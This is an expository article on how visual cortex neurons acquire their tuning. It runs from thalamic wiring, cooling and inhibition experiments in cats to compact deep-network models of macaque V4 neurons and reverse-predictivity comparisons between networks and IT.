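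In 2001 Alonso, Reid and a colleague reported on 221 pairs of cells, each made up of a thalamic cell and a simple cell with overlapping receptive fields. The thalamic cell's axon and the simple cell's branches should have met in every pair, because neighbouring cells in this part of the brain respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. Only 33% of the pairs had a detectable connection, so thalamic axons don't connect to every cell they touch. *Three rules govern thalamocortical connectivity of fast-spike inhibitory interneurons* attributes some of this selectivity to thalamic axons losing many of their early connections during development.

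These experiments support the row of thalamic inputs, but they don't show that it is enough to produce a simple cell's tuning. Thalamic axons make only a small proportion of the synapses on a simple cell, and most of the others come from within the cortex. Neighbouring thalamic cells of the same kind often fire at nearly the same time, which may give their synapses more influence than their number suggests. Researchers had to remove the cortical input to find out how much tuning the thalamic input provides alone.

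### Cooling the cortex

Ferster, Chung and Wheat (1996) noted in *Orientation selectivity of thalamic input to simple cells of cat visual cortex* that the origin of tilt preference was still controversial more than 30 years after the original proposal. Several experiments and simulations had suggested that the thalamic connections were not well organised by tilt, and that the preference arose from connections within the cortex.

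Ferster and colleagues cooled a patch of a cat's visual cortex until its cells could hardly fire. The thalamus lies deep in the brain, far from the cooled patch, so its cells kept sending signals to the simple cells. The researchers couldn't use a cooled simple cell's firing to measure its input, so they placed an electrode inside the cell and measured its voltage. The voltage changes that remained came mainly from the thalamus.

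After cooling, the remaining input was much smaller than usual, but its tuning for tilt was about the same as before. If connections within the cortex created the tuning, that input should have been about the same at every tilt. Suppose a line raises the voltage by 10 millivolts at the best tilt and 4 at the worst before cooling, and by 3 and 1.2 afterward. The ratio between the two tilts hasn't changed. This suggests that the rest of the cortex amplifies a preference that the thalamic input already has.

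The result is harder to use as a measure of how much the thalamus contributes, because cooling also weakens the synapses that the thalamic axons make. The remaining voltage therefore probably understates their usual effect. Voltage also differs from firing rate, because a cell fires only when its voltage crosses a threshold. This makes its spikes more sharply tuned than its input, and other connections could sharpen them further.

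### Inhibition within the cortex

The main rival account attributes this sharpening to inhibitory cells. In its strong form, the thalamic input has at most a weak preference for one tilt, and inhibition from neighbouring cortical cells removes the responses to other tilts. Adam Sillito provided early evidence for this account in 1975. When he used a drug to block inhibition in the cat's visual cortex, many cells became less selective.

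But a drug released outside a cell also reaches its neighbours. If the neighbours become more active and respond to more tilts, the recorded cell receives more excitation at the wrong tilts, even if inhibition normally contributes little to its tuning. In 1994 Sacha Nelson and colleagues blocked inhibition only inside single cells, leaving the surrounding circuit intact. These cells stayed selective, so the strong form of the account is probably wrong for them.

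A better argument for inhibition concerns contrast. Suppose the thalamic input to a simple cell is 10 for a high-contrast line at the best tilt and 6 for one tilted by 30 degrees, and that reducing the contrast to 60% reduces both values to 60%. The cell could ignore weak input by means of a fixed threshold of 5, or it could receive inhibition that is the same at every tilt but grows with contrast:

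| | Best tilt, high contrast | 30° away, high contrast | Best tilt, low contrast | 30° away, low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalamic input | 10 | 6 | 6 | 3.6 |
| After a fixed threshold of 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After inhibition of 5 × contrast | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0.6 |

With the fixed threshold, the cell responds to the tilted line only at high contrast, so its tuning curve is wider there. With the inhibition, the response to the tilted line is a fifth of the best response at both contrasts. Real simple cells behave more like the last row, because their tuning width stays about the same when contrast changes. A sum of thalamic inputs with a fixed threshold therefore can't fully explain their tuning.

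Even so, the model may be missing something other than inhibition. In *Mechanisms of Neuronal Computation in Mammalian Visual Cortex*, Priebe and Ferster (2012) argue that many such properties follow from Hubel and Wiesel's model once it includes realistic features of neurons and synapses. One such feature is that a cell's voltage varies randomly between repeats of the same stimulus. At low contrast, an input that averages 3.6 will sometimes exceed the threshold of 5 by chance and make the cell fire. This variation is larger at low contrast, so it widens the tuning curve where the fixed threshold would make it too narrow.

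At least for simple cells in cats, researchers now mainly dispute how much the cortex adds to the thalamic preference, not whether that preference exists. The cortex could add to it by inhibition, by excitation between cells with similar preferences, or by both. A tuning curve can't show how much each contributes, because quite different mixtures would produce almost the same curve.

### Responses and wiring from the same mouse

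Paired recordings test one connection at a time, but the MICrONS project, which published its main results in 2025, mapped the connections in about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. Researchers first recorded the activity of roughly 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos. They then cut the same tissue into very thin slices, imaged the slices with electron microscopes, and traced more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. For part of this tissue, they could match a cell's responses to its connections.

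The researchers used a digital twin to describe each neuron's responses and to separate the features it responds to from the location of its receptive field. Two neurons may be unconnected only because their branches never come close, so the researchers compared connected pairs with pairs whose branches came close without forming a synapse. Excitatory neurons with similar feature preferences were more likely to connect, both within and between layers and visual areas. After accounting for how close the branches were, neurons with similar receptive field locations were no more likely to connect.

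We would expect this rule if complex cells pool simple cells with the same preferred tilt. We would also expect it if similar cells excite one another and so amplify a preference they already have, as the cooling experiment suggested. The thalamic cells' bodies lie outside the mapped volume, and nobody recorded their responses, so we can't tell from the data whether their fields lie in rows. The map also comes from a single mouse, and mouse cortex may not be organized like a cat's or a monkey's.

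### One small model for each V4 neuron

Rows of round receptive fields can't explain cells in V4, many of which prefer curves, textures or dots. Nobody has a wiring map of V4 that includes the cells' responses, so Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, used models of V4 neurons to look for how these preferences could be built. The millions of weights in a large digital twin are almost as hard to understand as the brain, so they trained an accurate large model and then shrank it until they could inspect every part.

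The large model has 60 million parameters. An image passes through the early and middle layers of ResNet50, whose weights are fixed, and then through a group of smaller convolutional networks trained on recordings of macaque V4 neurons. The model averages these networks' predictions, which cancels some of their errors because each network overfits the recordings differently.

The team alternated between collecting data and training the model. The 2023 preprint *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex* reports that they chose many of the images for a session by running 500,000 photographs through the current model and picking those on which its smaller networks disagreed most, since the neurons' responses to these would be the most informative. They also used "gaudy" images, made by pushing every colour value in a photograph to its minimum or maximum. According to Cold Spring Harbor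 Laboratory's *AI, monkey brains, and the virtue of small thinking*, the finished model predicted responses over 30% better than competing models.

The team then made a separate small model for each neuron:

1. Run 12 million photographs through the large model and record its predictions for the neuron.
2. Train a five-layer network with up to 100 filters per layer to reproduce these predictions.
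3. Remove the filters that contribute least to the output, and retrain the network.
4. Stop when accuracy has dropped by 5% compared with the large model.

The first step is necessary because a monkey can't look at millions of photographs. In the preprint, the same small network explained only about 11% of the variance in a typical neuron's responses when the team trained it directly on the recordings. The large model can supply as many training examples as the small one needs.

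The small models have about 5,000 times fewer parameters than the large one and comparable accuracy. ScienceBlog's *Shrunken AI Models Reveal How the Brain's Visual Neurons Actually Work* reports roughly 10,000 parameters and fewer than 200 filters per neuron. Models of V1 and IT neurons also shrank a great deal, so the result isn't limited to V4.

### Showing the preferred images to the monkeys

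A small model could predict a neuron's responses to ordinary photographs and still be wrong about which images the neuron responds to most strongly. To check this, Cowley and colleagues found the models' preferred images and showed them to the monkeys in later sessions. ScienceBlog reports that the neurons responded more strongly to these images than to 98% of randomly chosen pictures.

The preprint compares two ways of finding maximally activating images, using 78 neurons in two monkeys. The best of 500,000 photographs produced about 2.4 times the average response to random photographs, and synthesised images produced about 2.5 times. The models predicted a clearer advantage for the synthesised images. Gradient ascent evidently found images whose effects the models overestimated, which is the usual risk with digital twins, though the error mattered little here.

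In a further test, the team changed a photograph's pixels in the direction that would most raise or lower the model's response, but so slightly that the photograph looked much the same. In the preprint, the real neurons' responses rose by 84% on average for changes meant to raise them and fell by 33% for changes meant to lower them. This test is more demanding than showing a strong preferred image, because most slight changes to a photograph would barely affect the neuron. A model has to capture the neuron's sensitivities in some detail to find one change that raises its response and another that lowers it.

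### Shared filters and a separate last step

The first three layers of the small models contain similar filters for edges, curves and colour contrasts, whatever the neuron prefers. The number of filters drops sharply between the third and fourth layers, and the models differ from there on. Cowley and colleagues call this drop the consolidation step, because each model combines many general features into a few that suit its own neuron.

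To test whether the early filters are interchangeable, the team built a model in which all the V4 neurons shared the same ones. ScienceBlog reports that V4 needed about ten shared filters, compared with five for V1 and 60 for IT. These are the smallest numbers that work at all well. In the preprint, ten filters in each of the three shared layers predicted V4 better than ResNet50's features did, but accuracy kept improving up to about 50 per layer. Random filters did worse than trained ones, so the shared set has to contain suitable features.

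If V4 works this way, a dot cell and a curve cell could combine signals from the same V1 and V2 cells in different ways. Similarly, the same curve detectors in InceptionV1 feed both circle units and spiral units.

### How the model detects a dot

Cowley and colleagues examined one model in detail and found that it responded most to images with three or four small dots. They confirmed in the monkeys that some V4 neurons respond the same way. Cowley told Michigan Public's *Scientists make a pocket-sized AI brain with help from monkey neurons* (2026) that the finding interested the team because primates are strongly drawn to eyes.

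The model preferred small dots, although it had no dot-shaped filter with an excitatory centre and an inhibitory surround, which would be the obvious way to build such a detector. To find the source of this preference, the team removed filters one at a time and tested the model with dots of different sizes. Removing one filter in the fourth layer made the response the same for every size. Removing any single third-layer filter had a weaker effect, so the fourth-layer filter had to be combining several of them.

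They next removed third-layer filters cumulatively, each time choosing the one whose loss mattered least. The preprint reports that the model still preferred small dots after losing 40 of its 54 third-layer filters. Six of the remaining filters explain most of the preference. Four respond to the curved corners of a dot, one for each corner, and excite the next stage. The other two respond to large edges and inhibit that stage.

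Position is the important part. Each corner filter places its output a short distance from the corner, towards the middle of the dot. If the dot is small, all four outputs land on the same spot and add up. If it is large, they land on four different spots. A simplified calculation shows the effect, with a threshold of 1 at each spot:

| Dot | Each corner filter | Where the outputs land | Inhibition | Highest total | After the threshold |
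|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 0.2 | One spot | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Small | 1 | One spot | 0.2 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Large | 1 | Four spots | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

A tiny dot fails to activate the dot detector because it hardly activates the corner filters. A large dot activates the corner filters fully, but it also fails because their outputs don't overlap and the dot's long edges cause inhibition. The detector prefers several dots mostly because the fourth-layer filter has large weights around its border, which favour dots with some space between them.

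A dot-shaped filter and a set of corner filters would both respond most to a small dot, so the preferred image alone would not distinguish them. A researcher who saw only that image would probably have guessed the dot-shaped filter.

### Why this is a hypothesis about the circuit

In InceptionV1, researchers read the weights that produce the unit's response. The dot model is a stand-in trained to match a neuron's responses, and the neuron may produce them differently. Two constructions can give the same response to every image, as in the case of units P and R. The dot model also matches its neuron imperfectly, which leaves room for still more constructions.

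The parts of the model don't correspond to cells. One convolutional filter would stand for many cells with receptive fields in different places. A single filter can also have both positive and negative weights, whereas a neuron in the cortex generally either excites or inhibits all the cells it connects to. The model has no feedback from later areas to earlier ones and no connections between neighbouring cells, although cortex has both. Some of the recorded "neurons" were probably small clusters of cells, as the preprint acknowledges.

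Cowley and colleagues therefore describe the result as a testable circuit hypothesis. It predicts that a dot-selective V4 neuron receives excitation, directly or through other cells, from earlier cells that respond to small curved corners, and inhibition that grows with large edges. It also predicts that the same V1 and V2 cells contribute to V4 neurons with very different preferences. Researchers could test the first prediction by silencing the cells that respond to large edges and seeing whether the dot neuron starts to respond to larger dots. They could test the second by tracing the connections.

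The V4 proposal is roughly where Hubel and Wiesel's was in 1962. They also explained a cell's responses by a short list of inputs, in their case a row of round receptive fields, and it took three decades for researchers to test the idea with paired recordings and cooling. The V4 proposal has one advantage, because the model had already predicted how the neurons would respond to images chosen to expose its errors. But those experiments tested only the model's output, not the steps inside it.

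### Predicting the model from the brain

To test more generally whether the inside of a model resembles the brain, researchers usually measure how well its units predict neurons. In *Reverse Predictivity*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026, Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar also measured how well neurons predict the model's units.

Predicting neurons from a network can give different results from predicting the network from neurons. Suppose a network has one unit that responds to fur and another that responds to fine grids, while a brain area has ten neurons that respond to fur to different degrees and none that respond to grids. The network predicts all ten neurons perfectly. The neurons predict the fur unit perfectly but carry no information about the grid unit. Someone who looked only at the usual score, which measures how well the network predicts the neurons, would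 conclude that the network matched the brain.

Muzellec and Kar used recordings from macaque IT. Their conference abstract, *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), describes 288 recording sites in two animals and 1,320 images. The images showed ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and faces, against various backgrounds. A further 300 showed the same objects as outlines, drawings and other stylised forms, according to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026).

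Models are usually tested by predicting neurons' responses from a network's units. Networks that scored well on this test explained about 50% of the variance in the neurons' responses, but many of their units could not be predicted from the neurons. This imbalance appeared in networks with very different designs, including AlexNet and a vision transformer.

The 288 sites are a tiny sample of IT, so a unit that seems to have no counterpart in the brain may have one among the neurons that nobody recorded. Muzellec and Kar compared the two monkeys to address this. Each monkey's neurons predicted the other's about equally well, so a small sample doesn't by itself produce an imbalance. This comparison is good evidence, but it doesn't fully resolve the problem, because both samples came from the same kind of recording and could miss the same kinds of neuron, while the test of a network can include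 every unit in a layer.

In a task with 45 pairs of objects, the tenth of units that neurons predicted best gave a better account of which images people and monkeys found difficult than the worst-predicted tenth did. This makes the difference between the two groups less likely to be an accident of sampling. Muzellec also reports, in *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar*, that larger networks and networks optimised for a single task predicted neurons better but were harder to predict from neurons. Efforts to make models better at predicting neurons may therefore have made some of them internally less like the brain.

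A high reverse score doesn't prove a shared construction either. *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski, 2026) raised the score by adding a training penalty that changed how a network's activity varied across images. When the effect was strongest, more of the variation fell along a few patterns shared by many units. IT neurons could then explain 29% of the variance in the network's units, up from 12%, but the network became somewhat worse at predicting the neurons. The gain may be partly because there was less to predict in the network's activity. In the extreme case, a network whose units all copied the fur unit would have a perfect reverse score but be a very poor model of IT.

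Muzellec and Kar tested large networks that had learned to recognise objects, so their result doesn't apply directly to Cowley's small models, which learned from neurons' responses. Pruning also removes most of the filters that a small model doesn't need, leaving fewer that could lack a counterpart in the brain. But a filter that the model needs can still lack one. To test this for the dot detector, researchers could record from V2 and check whether its cells predict the outputs of the four corner filters.
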